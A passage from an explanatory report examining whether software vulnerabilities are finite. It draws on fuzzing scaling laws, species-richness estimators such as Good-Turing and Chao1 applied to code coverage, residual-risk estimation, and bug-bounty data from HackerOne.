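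Vlcek's main example of a search that never finishes is OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the internet. He writes that a decade of continuous automated analysis keeps producing findings in the same targets. He thinks the total number of security bugs is finite but far from exhausted, and that each improvement in tools makes it possible to find a new set of flaws.

That may be right, but continuing finds in OpenSSL don't prove it, because developers keep changing the code. To rule out new code, you need to know when each flaw was introduced. The FFmpeg flaw is the most informative of these cases because AISLE gives its age, 19 years. It shows that years of testing had missed at least one serious flaw. But AISLE's announcements don't include a curve of what fuzzers were still finding in FFmpeg at the time, so the case doesn't show that the earlier search had levelled off. A slow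 logarithmic search also occasionally finds a very old flaw. In OpenBSD, for example, people were still finding foundational flaws about every six weeks after more than seven years.

Vlcek also reports that different analysis engines, run on identical code, find sets of flaws that barely overlap. He takes this as a sign that each engine covers a different part of the problem, but two copies of the same engine could produce the same result. If a program has 1,000 equally hard flaws and each copy independently finds 20, the copies will share less than one find on average. A small overlap can therefore mean that both searches have barely started and could still find most of the flaws. It can also mean that each engine has nearly exhausted a different set of flaws, and only then would the plateau be due to the search method.

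His other evidence is the price of exploits. According to Vlcek, the highest advertised payment rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and is now between $7 million and $9 million. He argues that prices would have fallen if AI had made valuable discoveries cheap. But prices also rise when buyers have more money, or when better defences mean that an attacker needs several flaws instead of one, so they are weak evidence of how many flaws are left.

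Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, goes further than Vlcek and sees no reason to doubt that the supply of vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited. He argues from the theory of computing rather than from counts. Rice's theorem says that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, and a tool that listed every vulnerability in any given program would have to do that. The theorem is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have a complete list for an arbitrary program. It doesn't show that every program has another flaw, because, as Spring acknowledges, people can sometimes prove specific properties of specific programs.

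A fair test of the AI results would start by running a fuzzer on one version of FFmpeg until it found almost nothing new. An AI system would then get a fixed budget to search the same version, and the fuzzer would get the same amount to continue. If the AI system found many more flaws, the plateau would have reflected the fuzzer's limits rather than a lack of remaining flaws. AISLE's announcements show what its tool found, but not what a fuzzer would have found for the same money.

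## What does a fuzzer find with more machines?

A fuzzer finds more with more machines, but each doubling usually adds only about as much as the last. Fuzzing tests this pattern more cleanly than vulnerability records do, because testers can measure a fuzzer's effort in inputs or machine time. The main evidence comes from Böhme and Falk, who derived three "empirical laws" from over four years of processor time spent fuzzing.

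### Simulating more machines

Böhme and Falk used two greybox fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL. They did four six-hour runs of LibFuzzer on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. They also did 20 six-hour runs on each of the 25 programs in Google's Fuzzer Test Suite, all of which contain a known vulnerability. They ran AFL ten times on each of six open-source programs, for 96 hours in most cases and for 90 days on libxml2, a library for reading XML files.

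A LibFuzzer run ends at the first crash, so it finds at most one vulnerability per program. The vulnerability counts are therefore totals across many programs, and they depend on how much the programs differ in difficulty. To see how discoveries accumulate within one program, you have to look at code coverage, where the species are branches or "features" (a branch together with how often an input took it).

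For their three laws, Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines instead of running them. They assumed that two machines produce twice as many inputs per minute and share every useful input instantly, so two machines repeat the one-machine run at double speed. To simulate 2ˣ machines, they divided every time stamp by 2ˣ. A branch that one machine reached after six hours counts as one that eight machines reached after 45 minutes. Real machines lose time coordinating, so new finds probably require more machines than in this simulation.

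Böhme and Falk set up their OSS-Fuzz experiments in a way that favoured continued growth in discoveries. They left out programs that crashed or reached saturation within a few minutes. They also removed the sample inputs that the projects supplied, because with those inputs the fuzzer often stopped finding new features almost at once. The OSS-Fuzz results therefore describe a search from scratch rather than one that resumes after years of fuzzing.

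### New finds are expensive and known finds are cheap

New finds grow roughly logarithmically with the number of machines, so each doubling adds about the same number. In 8-minute campaigns on the Test Suite, 32 machines found about four more vulnerabilities than one machine did. A logarithmic curve explained 97.26% of the variation in the average count (R²). For the OSS-Fuzz programs, R² was 98.83% for the number of crashing runs and above 99% for both measures of coverage, though over only three doublings. Böhme and Falk state the law as an upper limit, with each doubling of the machines adding at most a constant number of new finds.

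These percentages are less decisive than they look. Suppose the number of finds followed a power law with exponent 0.3, so that each doubling of machines raised the total by 23%. A straight line fitted to the totals at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 machines, plotted against the number of doublings, would still have an R² of 97.8%. But at 1,024 machines, the power law gives eight times the one-machine total, while a line drawn through the totals at 1 and 32 machines gives less than five times. Böhme and Falk have published their data and scripts, so anyone can fit both curves.

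With more machines, a fuzzer finds the vulnerabilities one machine can find proportionally faster. With 512 simulated machines, LibFuzzer exposed the Test Suite vulnerabilities in less than a minute, compared with 5 hours and 40 minutes on one machine. The simulation guarantees this speedup because it divides every time stamp by 512, which turns 340 minutes into 40 seconds regardless of how the fuzzer behaves.

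The third law concerns the chance of finding a given vulnerability. Plotted against doublings of the number of machines, this chance follows an S-shaped curve. The formula for Q(n) gives this curve for blackbox fuzzers, and Böhme and Falk also observed it with greybox fuzzers. The number of machines at which the chance starts to rise varies greatly between vulnerabilities. In all twenty runs, a single machine found the flaw in c-ares, a library for looking up internet addresses, in under 20 seconds. LibFuzzer never found the flaws in two other libraries, harfbuzz and lcms, even though its six hours correspond to 1,080 machines working for 20 seconds.

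Böhme and Falk use a hypothetical case to show how many more machines it takes to find new bugs. Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million for a month, and finds and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker would then need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find five more. They put the chance that an attacker with 5 million machines finds a new one at about 15% or less. That looks too low. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so at the same rate, doubling from 2.5 million to 5 million machines should find 0.75 bugs on average, which gives a roughly even chance of finding at least one.

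### Why a thousand S-curves make a line

To explain the straight line, Böhme and Falk simulated a blackbox fuzzer. They gave each flaw a random number X between 0 and 32 and set one machine's chance of finding that flaw within the time budget at 2^(−X). These chances follow the log-even spread described earlier. They ran the simulation five times each with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 flaws, using up to 2²⁰ (about a million) machines.

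Each flaw's chance of being found follows its own S-curve, rising from 5% to 95% within about six doublings. The flaw adds almost nothing to the total before that rise, or after it, because by then it has almost certainly been counted. With 1,000 flaws spread over 32 doublings, about 31 reach their turning point in each doubling. As some curves flatten, about as many others start to climb, so the total rises at a nearly constant rate. With only ten flaws, there can be gaps between climbs, so the total rises unevenly.

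The line is also straight because the simulation stops early. Finding the rarest flaws takes about 2³² machines, twelve doublings beyond the end of the chart. In a longer simulation, the line would have levelled off once the fuzzer had found all 1,000 flaws.

The result depends on how the flaws' chances of being found are distributed. When Böhme and Falk spread these chances evenly between 0 and 1 instead, each further doubling added less and less. They consider an even spread unrealistic because ten times as many machines would then find most of the flaws. They infer from the straight lines in their real data that real flaws have very unequal chances. This inference is reasonable for flaws within reach of the experiments, but the data provide little evidence about rarer ones.

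Crash counts for each bug also show that bugs have very unequal chances of being found, though those chances may follow a different spread. Mingyi Zhao and Peng Liu, in *Empirical Analysis and Modeling of Black-Box Mutational Fuzzing*, found that a few bugs caused many crashes while most caused only a few. They modelled a bug's chance as a power of its rank. Their fits imply that each doubling of effort eventually multiplies the number of bugs found by about 1.37 for ffmpeg, the video tool, and by about 1.22 for jpegtran, which edits JPEG images. This power-law growth would eventually exceed Böhme and Falk's upper limit. But Zhao and Liu assumed the power law and chose the exponent that best reproduced the number of bugs found, so their fits don't rule out a log-even spread. Even if the power law holds, a curve like jpegtran's would look almost straight over five doublings on Böhme and Falk's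 charts.

### Where the line bends

The results for the six AFL programs fit the straight line less well. The number of inputs AFL saved followed the line for three of the programs, with R² above 97%, and grew more slowly for the other three. Map coverage, the share of entries marked in the table AFL uses to record branches, also mostly grew more slowly. On Wireshark, the network analyser, 64 machines achieved no more map coverage in 45 minutes than eight did.

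On libxml2, map coverage unexpectedly sped up. Böhme and Falk continued these runs for three months, the equivalent of 2,880 machines for 45 minutes, and found two straight stretches, each with R² above 99%. A saved input may have opened up a part of the program that the fuzzer could not enter before, or libxml2 may have a second group of branches that are harder to reach. The second explanation is possible even if the chance of reaching each branch stays fixed, because a curve that always flattens when plotted against effort can still steepen when plotted against the logarithm of effort.

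The closest thing to a replication is *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), which examined runs of seven days instead of six hours. The runs covered 11 fuzzers on 32 programs and took more than a century of processor time. Branch coverage rose in a straight line against the logarithm of time for 22 programs, and did so after the first hour for seven more. Only one program, jsoncpp, showed a ceiling, which leaves two programs undescribed. Wireshark showed no ceiling, so its earlier plateau was probably due to Böhme and Falk's fuzzer, starting inputs or measure of coverage.

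Liyanage and colleagues also ran AFL++, a community-maintained extension of AFL, on six programs for a week. They report the average number of basic blocks (stretches of code without branches) covered. The gains below are the increase in each period divided by the number of doublings in that period.

| Program | New blocks per doubling, 15 minutes to 3 hours | 3 hours to 1 day | 1 day to 1 week |
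|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 331 | 70 | 2,586 |
| freetype2 | 115 | 103 | 324 |
| gif2png | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| jasper | 31 | 96 | 223 |
| jsoncpp | 32 | 6 | 4 |
| readelf | 104 | 95 | 121 |

If growth were logarithmic, the three numbers in each row would be equal. Readelf's are nearly equal, but ffmpeg's are not. Ffmpeg gained only 209 blocks between the third hour and the end of the first day, then 7,259 more by the end of the week. A tester who looked at the curve after one day would have thought the search was almost finished. Five of the six programs gained more per doubling in the last period than in the one before, which goes against Böhme and Falk's upper limit.

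A fuzzer can run out of new code to cover. On five small test programs of 173 to 570 lines, AFL++ had covered everything it could reach after at most a million inputs. Larger projects can also appear finished after years of fuzzing. Of the 138 OSS-Fuzz projects that Liyanage and colleagues checked, 72% had no more functions covered than five months earlier. They call these projects saturated, but slow logarithmic growth would look much the same, because five more months is just 0.12 of a doubling for a project that has already been fuzzed for five years.

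Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in 878 OSS-Fuzz projects. Fuzzers found bugs at a high rate early on because many already existed when fuzzing began. Coverage generally kept rising afterwards, but developers were changing the programs throughout, so some of that rise may come from new code.

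*Raise or Check?* (2026) estimates how much extra fuzzing it takes to find more vulnerabilities in such projects. It compares rules for deciding when to fuzz a project for longer, based on which past vulnerabilities each rule would have caught. The rule that needed the fewest extra days per vulnerability would have caught 121 vulnerabilities with 11,084 additional days of fuzzing, or about 92 days each.

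### Would a better fuzzer change the curve?

Böhme and Falk asked practitioners on Twitter about their results and printed some of the replies in their paper. Andrey Konovalov thought that finding new bugs faster would take a better fuzzer rather than more copies of an existing one. Cornelius Aschermann pointed out that better mutations and feedback can make a bug orders of magnitude easier to find, for example when a fuzzer knows the grammar of the input format. Böhme and Falk agree that testers need smarter fuzzers. Their laws apply when the fuzzer stays the same and only the number of machines changes.

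The "bad!" program from the first section shows how much a better method can matter. On Böhme's computer, a blackbox fuzzer takes 6.3 seconds to generate the four billion inputs it needs on average, while a greybox fuzzer finds the crash in 150 microseconds. Matching that with blackbox fuzzers would take about 42,000 machines, or more than fifteen doublings. A whitebox fuzzer, which analyses the program's code to work out an input for each path, would need only about three inputs here, but a more sophisticated method can also be slower. According to Böhme, simple random fuzzers have sometimes found more bugs in a limited time, and they do better when a whitebox fuzzer takes too long over each input.

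*FunFuzz* (2026) describes a fuzzer in which a language model writes programs to test compilers, and the most useful programs guide later attempts. With a single group of test programs, it covered 27.1% more lines of the G++ compiler in 24 hours than an earlier fuzzer, Fuzz4All. Using five cooperating groups instead of one added only about 3%.

Böhme and Falk's model doesn't support their comparison of small fuzzer improvements to compound interest. If a new fuzzer doubles the chance of hitting every rare flaw, it finds about as many as the old one would on twice the machines. Under logarithmic growth, that adds a fixed number of finds, however long the search lasts. For the advantage to keep growing, the new fuzzer would have to help most with the rarest flaws, which would change how the chances are distributed across flaws.

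Hamelin argues in *Preprint survey* that a fuzzer that understood the format of its inputs, and the order in which a program visits its branches, might find some new flaws without exponentially more machines. Once it had found most of the flaws it could reach, the number of machines needed would again grow exponentially with each new flaw. That is plausible, but this growth can begin long before that point. With a log-even spread, each new flaw requires multiplying the number of machines by a constant factor from the start.

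*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) uses a model in which the rate of discovery falls as a power of time, and a smaller exponent represents a more creative tester. In this model, blackbox fuzzers that mutate existing inputs find practically nothing after a few months. The other three searchers, one of them an AI system with a human tester's exponent and ten times the speed, still find flaws ten years later. These results follow from the exponents chosen for the model, so they show only how much the search method could matter.

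Böhme and Falk's mathematics also covers only blackbox fuzzers, while their main data come from greybox ones. They acknowledge this and reply that the two sets of curves look almost identical. That is encouraging, but different processes can produce the same shape. A greybox fuzzer's chances change whenever it saves a useful input, which may explain the late jump in ffmpeg.

Henk Poley, another practitioner, pointed out that if growth is roughly logarithmic, testers find more flaws by spreading their effort over many programs. Suppose each of ten programs yields ten flaws every time the testing time doubles, counting from the first hour. A tester who spends 1,000 hours on one program finds about 100 flaws, while one who spends 100 hours on each of the ten finds about 660.

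### Machines that do not share their finds

Böhme and Falk checked their assumption of free sharing in a preliminary experiment with up to 32 fuzzers running at once. They compared blackbox fuzzers, greybox fuzzers that each kept their own queue of saved inputs, and greybox fuzzers that shared one queue. Sharing greatly increased the number of branches covered. Without it, adding greybox fuzzers helped little more than adding blackbox ones.

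The "bad!" program shows why. One greybox fuzzer needs about 10,000 inputs to find the crash. If 32 fuzzers share every saved input, each has to generate only about 320. If they share nothing, each has to find all four characters by itself, and even the quickest needs about 2,500 inputs on average, so 32 machines are only about four times as fast as one.

Separate copies also repeat each other's work. On C compilers in the *FunFuzz* experiments, several independent copies of Fuzz4All did worse than one, though on C++ compilers they did somewhat better. *Dynamic Conformance Testing of WebGPU Through Specification-Driven Mutation* (2026) describes a similar loss in tests of the software that lets web pages use a computer's graphics processor. In one setting, six tests running together on one computer reached 131 distinct places in the code, compared with 195 for one test running alone. This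 is probably because the six competed for the same hardware and got less done before their time limits, which separate machines would avoid.

Coordination can recover some of the loss. *DynamiQ* (2025) presents a system that divides the program among processor cores so that they duplicate less work. Compared with five cores, ten increased coverage by 3.43% on average across 18 programs, and fifteen increased it by 6.65%. Going from ten cores to fifteen helped almost as much as going from five to ten, whereas logarithmic growth would have made the total gain at fifteen cores about 5.4%. Three settings are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

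Even here, tripling the cores increased coverage by less than 7%. If one fuzzer covers a few per cent more code than another in the same time, the second may therefore need two or three times as many machines to match it. For this reason, Böhme and Falk recommend comparing fuzzers by how long they take to find the same bugs or reach the same coverage.

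## Can a search estimate what it has missed?

A search can estimate fairly well how likely its next trial is to find something new. Estimating how much is left to find is harder, and on large programs searches have often found more than the estimated total. The formulas for these estimates come from ecology and use the number of species seen only once or twice. Böhme's STADS framework ("Software Testing and Analysis as Discovery of Species") applies them to software.

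### The chance that the next trial is new

Ecologists call a species seen exactly once a singleton. If a search has run n trials and has f₁ singletons, the Good-Turing estimate of the discovery probability is

f₁ / n

With 20 singletons after a million trials, the next trial has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of finding a new species, so the search should need about 50,000 more trials to find one. Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented this estimate, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

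The estimate works because the order of trials doesn't matter if they are independent and each species' chance of being hit stays constant. Suppose also that each trial hits exactly one species. Each of the million trials was then equally likely to come last. The last trial finds a new species only if no other trial hit that species, which makes the species a singleton. Twenty of the million trials hit a singleton, so the last one had a 20 in a million chance of finding a new species, and the next one's chance is almost the same. A count of 20 typically varies by four or five through luck, so the estimate could easily be off by a fifth.

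Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library, counting each path through the program as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had 447 singletons, which gives a discovery probability of about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it had 95 singletons, which gives less than one in a million. A tester judging by the time since the last new path would have thought discovery was becoming more likely, because that time was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark.

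The number of singletons also indicates the shape of the discovery curve, because it is roughly n times the current rate of new finds. It stays constant if every doubling of effort adds the same number of finds, rises under power-law growth, and falls towards zero as the curve levels off.

### How many species are left?

To estimate the total, Anne Chao's 1984 formula also uses f₂, the number of species seen exactly twice. The Chao1 estimate is

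S_obs + f₁² / (2f₂)

where S_obs is the number of species seen so far. If a search has seen 300 species, 20 of them once and 10 of them twice, the estimate is 300 + 400/20, or 320.

To derive this, suppose all species are equally common and the search has hit each one λ times on average. The number hit once should then be λ times the number never hit, and the number hit twice should be λ/2 times the number hit once. Here 2f₂/f₁ is 1, so λ is 1, and the search has missed about as many species as it has seen once. If some species are rarer than others, the missed ones tend to be rarer than the singletons, and there must be more of them to produce the same 20 singletons. Chao1 is therefore a lower bound on the total, apart from chance variation. Chao argued that nobody can do better than a lower bound, because any number of extremely rare species could share the small remaining probability.

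The three hypothetical programs described earlier show how low the bound can be. These are the expected values after 1,000 trials.

| Program | Flaws seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Chao1 total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 flaws, equal chances | 202 | 117.8 | 58.9 | 320 | 320 |
| 320 flaws, log-even chances | 108 | 14.4 | 7.2 | 122 | 320 |
| Endless list, chances falling as 1/rank² | 43 | 21.9 | 5.5 | 87 | No limit |

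When all flaws have equal chances of being found, the estimate is exactly right. For the log-even program, the estimate is 122, but the search finds more flaws than that before its 3,000th trial. After a million trials, the search has found 208 flaws and the estimate has risen to 222. The estimate stays about 14 above the number found until the search gets close to the rarest flaws. For the endless list, the estimate is always about twice the number found so far.

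The same thing happens on real software. Liyanage and colleagues tested seven formulas for the total, including a version of Chao's for inputs that cover several pieces of code at once. On the five small programs that AFL++ had covered completely, six of the seven came within 15% of the true total on average after an initial period. They then tried the formulas on the six larger programs from the earlier table of AFL++'s gains, with 30 week-long runs each. The figures are average basic-block counts.

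| Program | Covered after one day | Estimated total after one day (seven formulas) | Covered after one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362 to 17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,439 to 7,068 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,004 to 4,517 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 2,782 to 3,105 | 3,056 |

On five of the six programs, AFL++ covered more in a week than the maximum that any of the seven formulas had estimated after a day. For gif2png and jsoncpp, all seven implied that the search was already complete. Liyanage and colleagues call these estimates false peaks, after the points that climbers mistake for the summit.

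AFL++ is a greybox fuzzer, so its chances of reaching each block change as it runs, which could have caused the errors. To rule this out, Liyanage and colleagues used the hit counts from the week-long runs to simulate a search with fixed chances, in which the true total was the number of blocks in the data. The false peaks remained. The estimates came within 3% of the true total only after about a tenth of the effort needed to cover everything. If full coverage takes 30 days, a tester gets a good estimate after about three, but a tester who doesn't know the total can't tell when the search has reached that point.

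The jackknife estimators were the most accurate formulas in these tests. The simplest one adds the number of singletons to the number of species seen, which also gives 320 in the worked example.

### How far ahead can a forecast reach?

Forecasting the next stretch of a search is easier than estimating the total. The search with 20 singletons should find at most about 20 new species in its next million trials, because the rate of discovery can only fall while the chances stay fixed. The Good-Toulmin formula refines this. If the search continues for t times as many trials as it has already run, the expected number of new species is

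t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …

where f₃ is the number of species seen three times, and so on. When the search doubles in length, t is 1 and each count enters the sum at face value. When t is 3, the formula multiplies the number of species seen ten times by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. One species more or less in that count, which is pure luck, would change the forecast by tens of thousands.

Chao and the ecologist Lou Jost use a more stable method, which assumes that the number of finds levels off at the estimated total. The accuracy of the forecast therefore depends on that estimate. After 1,000 trials on the log-even program, the method predicts 9 more flaws by trial 2,000, 14 more by trial 8,000 and still 14 more by trial one million. The true numbers are 10, 30 and 100. Chao and Jost advise against forecasting beyond twice the length of the sample.

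Böhme tested their method on libjpeg-turbo, making eleven forecasts of the share of program statements that AFL would cover. Eight were within one percentage point, but in five of those cases coverage barely changed, so a forecast of no change would have done as well. The worst forecast came early in the search, when the method predicted after ten minutes that coverage would be 71.7% at 15 minutes, but AFL reached 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to the way AFL builds on what it has already found.

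### From new code to undiscovered bugs

When a fuzzer has found no bugs, the tester wants to know the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input reveals one. The discovery probability, the chance that the next input finds a new species, is an upper limit on this risk as long as every input that reveals a new bug also finds a new species.

This depends on what the tester counts as a species. Suppose a program divides 1 by x − 7. Every input takes the same path through the code, but the program crashes when x is 7. If the species are paths, the crash adds no new species, and the limit fails. Böhme avoids this by defining a species as a path together with whether the input crashed, so a crash on a familiar path counts as a new species.

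The right definition makes the inequality true, but it doesn't guarantee a good estimate. In the division example, the only species seen before the first crash is the ordinary path. After two inputs, that path is no longer a singleton, so the Good-Turing estimate drops to zero even though the bug is still there. Böhme's framework rests on the hypothesis that the rare species already seen contain almost all the information about those not yet seen. This hypothesis is plausible for a program with thousands of paths ranging from common to very rare, but not for a program with one ordinary path and one bug.

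The limit also covers only the inputs that this fuzzer can generate, not those of an attacker with a different tool.

### Several discoveries in one input

Code coverage breaks the assumption that each trial hits exactly one species, because a single input usually runs many blocks of code. The first input to enter a long branch with 1,000 blocks creates up to 1,000 singletons at once. In a made-up example in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the 100th input enters such a branch and raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. The Good-Turing figure jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is too high to be a probability. For code coverage, the figure estimates the average number of new blocks per input, called the coverage rate, which is at least as high as the discovery probability and can be far higher.

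Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one singleton and divide that number by n. In the example, three inputs do, so the estimate is 0.03. The statisticians Ma and Chao developed the method with Chinese poems in mind, where several rare characters may appear together in one line.

Lee and Böhme tested both estimates on eight programs with a blackbox version of AFL++, which ignores coverage. They ran it 20 times on each program and checked each estimate against what the fuzzer found when it generated the same number of inputs again. The new estimate's error was typically about a fifth of the Good-Turing error. On the SQLite database, the discovery probability fell to 1 in 1,000 after about 6 minutes. The new estimate reached that level after 7 minutes and the Good-Turing estimate after almost 6 hours. Both estimates did badly on libpcap, a library for capturing network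 traffic, where the fuzzer found little and the true probability was tiny.

The table shows one run on each of two programs. "Later inputs" are those that reached new code when the fuzzer doubled the number of inputs.

| Running time | FreeType: inputs with a singleton | FreeType: later inputs | libpng: inputs with a singleton | libpng: later inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 71 | 68 | 44 | 27 |
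| 10 minutes | 55 | 52 | 26 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 57 | 61 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 hours | 51 | 47 | 9 | 1 |
| 24 hours | 59 | 58 | 6 | 3 |

The figures for FreeType, a font library, stay roughly constant, as they should when growth is logarithmic. Those for libpng, an image library, fall towards zero because its curve is levelling off. A tester can therefore tell these two shapes apart without knowing either program's total, although one run each is not much evidence. The raw number of singleton blocks would have been misleading for FreeType. It rose from 183 to 425 over the day because the inputs that found new code each added more blocks as the day went on.

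Even the better estimate is far too high as a measure of the risk from bugs. On four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find within a day, the estimate's average error was between 38 and 348 times the true risk, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for Good-Turing. The chance of reaching new code is much higher than the chance of finding a bug, because most newly reached code contains none.

A blackbox tester can get a tighter limit without counting species. If a million independent inputs have caused no crash, the tester can be 95% confident that the chance of a crash per input is below 3 in a million, because if it were higher, that many inputs would cause at least one crash more than 95% of the time. The Good-Turing limit in the worked example is 20 in a million.

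### When the search learns from its finds

None of this carries over directly to a greybox fuzzer, which builds later inputs from earlier ones. In the "bad!" example, the fuzzer changes one character at a time, so at first the next input cannot cause the crash. Once the fuzzer has saved an input with the first three characters right, the next input has a 1 in 4,096 chance of causing it. A long run of crash-free inputs before that point is no evidence about the risk after it.

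*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this effect adaptive bias. It argues that testers cannot estimate residual risk directly in a greybox search and should use the discovery probability as an upper limit on it. In the "bad!" example, the chance that the next input finds another correct character starts at 1 in 1,024 and falls to 1 in 4,096, but never drops below the chance of a crash.

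Böhme and colleagues found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzers put the discovery probability much too low. An engineer who stopped when the estimate reached an acceptable level might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer for the true probability to reach it. One likely reason is that the fuzzer keeps mutating its saved inputs. Many of the resulting inputs take the same path again, so singletons disappear faster than undiscovered paths.

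Estimates of the total can also be too high or too low. In Böhme's week-long run of AFL on libjpeg-turbo, the Chao1 estimate from his figures was about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

Böhme and colleagues proposed two corrections. The reset estimator restarts its count of singletons each time the fuzzer saves an input, or after every few saves, because the chances stay fixed between saves. The mean local estimator makes a separate estimate for each saved input from that input's mutations, then averages the estimates, weighting each by how often the fuzzer picks that input.

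Lee and Böhme later compared the two corrections on their eight programs with coverage feedback switched on. On average, the reset estimator put the discovery probability too low by a factor of about 2,600, and the mean local estimator put it too high by a factor of about 70. Changing the mean local estimator to count groups of singletons that appeared together reduced its average error to a factor of about 33, with individual programs ranging from about two on SQLite to nearly 700 on jsoncpp. Part of the remaining error comes from newly saved inputs, which get a very high default value until the fuzzer has tried them. Overestimating the discovery probability wastes machine time, but underestimating it by a factor of 2,600 could lead a tester to conclude that a program is safe.

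Forecasts need a similar correction. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) divide a greybox run into overlapping stretches and shuffle the data within each. A shuffled stretch behaves like a short blackbox search with fixed probabilities, so the usual coverage-rate estimate applies. They then plot these estimates against time on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it.

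Liyanage, Lee and colleagues tested this on 30 week-long AFL++ runs for each of five programs. When they forecast half a run's length ahead, their error was at least ten times smaller than that of Chao and Jost's method on four of the five, especially for runs longer than 50 hours. Chao and Jost's forecasts were mostly too low and got worse the further ahead they went. The new method's error stayed about the same up to three times the length of the run, the furthest they tested, though its forecasts for freetype2 were consistently too high. They left out ffmpeg because it needed too much memory, so the method has not been tested on the late jump in coverage that makes ffmpeg hard to predict.

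The slope of the fitted line helps indicate whether finds will run out. The total has a ceiling if the coverage rate falls faster than 1/t, but not if it falls as 1/t or more slowly. The slope may not last, though, because the record is short.

Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, plan to test a simpler rule. An earlier thesis proposed that estimates of the total become reliable once the number of species seen once equals the number seen twice, because coverage feedback has little effect by then. Attanayake and colleagues will compare greybox and blackbox estimates at that point, and also use ten generated programs whose amount of reachable code is known. They have not yet published results.

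The three hypothetical programs suggest that the signal may come very late. With equal chances, the number of singletons equals the number of species seen twice after about 2,000 trials, when the search has found 87% of the flaws. With log-even chances, there are twice as many singletons as species seen twice until the search nears the rarest flaws, billions of trials later. For the endless list, the ratio stays at four to one. The rule could therefore work well for detecting when a curve is levelling off, but a search whose finds grow steadily with the logarithm of trials might never reach that point within anyone's budget.

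## What do bug bounties and penetration tests show about human effort?

Bug bounty records suggest that new searchers keep finding new flaws, while most people find only one or two in any one company's software and then stop. It is less clear why they stop, because the records list what people found but not how long they looked. Someone who ran out of ideas looks the same as someone who left for better-paid work. Penetration-testing experiments can log the attackers' time, but they are small, and work based on them is mostly about how long it takes to break in once.

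### Thirty-five bounty schemes

HackerOne, a website that runs bug bounties for companies, opened in December 2013. For *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues collected the dates and amounts of the rewards paid by 35 public schemes on the site.

In most schemes, weekly discoveries peaked within weeks of launch and then declined. Maillart and colleagues normalised each scheme's weekly discoveries and took the median across all 35 schemes. The median fell roughly as t^(−0.4), where t is the number of weeks since launch. The cumulative total therefore grows roughly as t^0.6, so each doubling of a scheme's age multiplies its total discoveries by about 1.5. This power-law growth showed no sign of levelling off after about two years. The fit is loose, with an R² of 79%, and some schemes behaved quite differently. Twitter's discoveries continued at an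 almost constant rate, and those of the social network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

The preprint gives the exponent as 0.34 in a plot label but as 0.40 in the text and caption. The abstract of the journal version, *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?*, also gives 0.40. The difference matters little, because the total would grow by 58% each time the elapsed time doubles with 0.34, and by 52% with 0.40. The curve is harder to reconcile with the preprint's remark that the initial peak accounts for most of the finds, because on a t^0.6 curve a scheme needs more than seven months to collect half of what it finds in two years. The median may not reflect large launch peaks in the busiest schemes.

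Across the schemes, the number of finds grew as h^1.10, where h is the number of researchers taking part, so a scheme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many finds. Identical people searching the same code independently could not produce an exponent above one, because they would increasingly repeat one another's finds. Maillart and colleagues suggest that each researcher's activity attracts others and sets off a cascade of discoveries. But some of the growth may be due to the size of the target, because a company with more code to search has more flaws and probably attracts more researchers.

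A few very productive people may also raise the exponent. *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), by the security firm Trail of Bits, summarises a study by Ryan Ellis and others in which a small number of researchers filed the most and the best reports and earned most of the money. A small crowd usually includes none of these people, while a large one usually includes several, so the typical number of finds per person can rise with crowd size even if nobody helps anyone else.

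The exponent also depends on who counts as a researcher. The data consist of rewards, and normally only the first person to report a flaw gets one. If h is the number of people who earned at least one reward, every researcher adds at least one find by definition. Someone who searched for a month and found nothing, or found only flaws that others had already reported, would not appear in the data. The exponent would then describe groups of successful searchers and would be a poor guide to what the next volunteer will find.

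### Does each person run dry?

Most researchers found very little in any one bug bounty scheme. Among those who found at least one flaw, the share who found a k-th fell as k^(−1.85), so about 28% found a second and 1.4% found a tenth. Maillart and colleagues conclude that each researcher runs out of flaws they can find. In their view, a researcher's skills and habits suit only a few flaws and people can't easily change how they think, whereas a newcomer with different skills starts afresh. Maillart and colleagues take this as support for the theory of Brady, Anderson and Ball, in which each new tester exposes faults that earlier ones missed.

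They also report an upper limit on how many flaws one researcher finds in one scheme. The limit is about 40 in the preprint's text but about 400 in a caption, and the journal version's abstract mentions only a "bounded number". Forty is more plausible, because all researchers together found 90 or more flaws in only nine of the 35 schemes.

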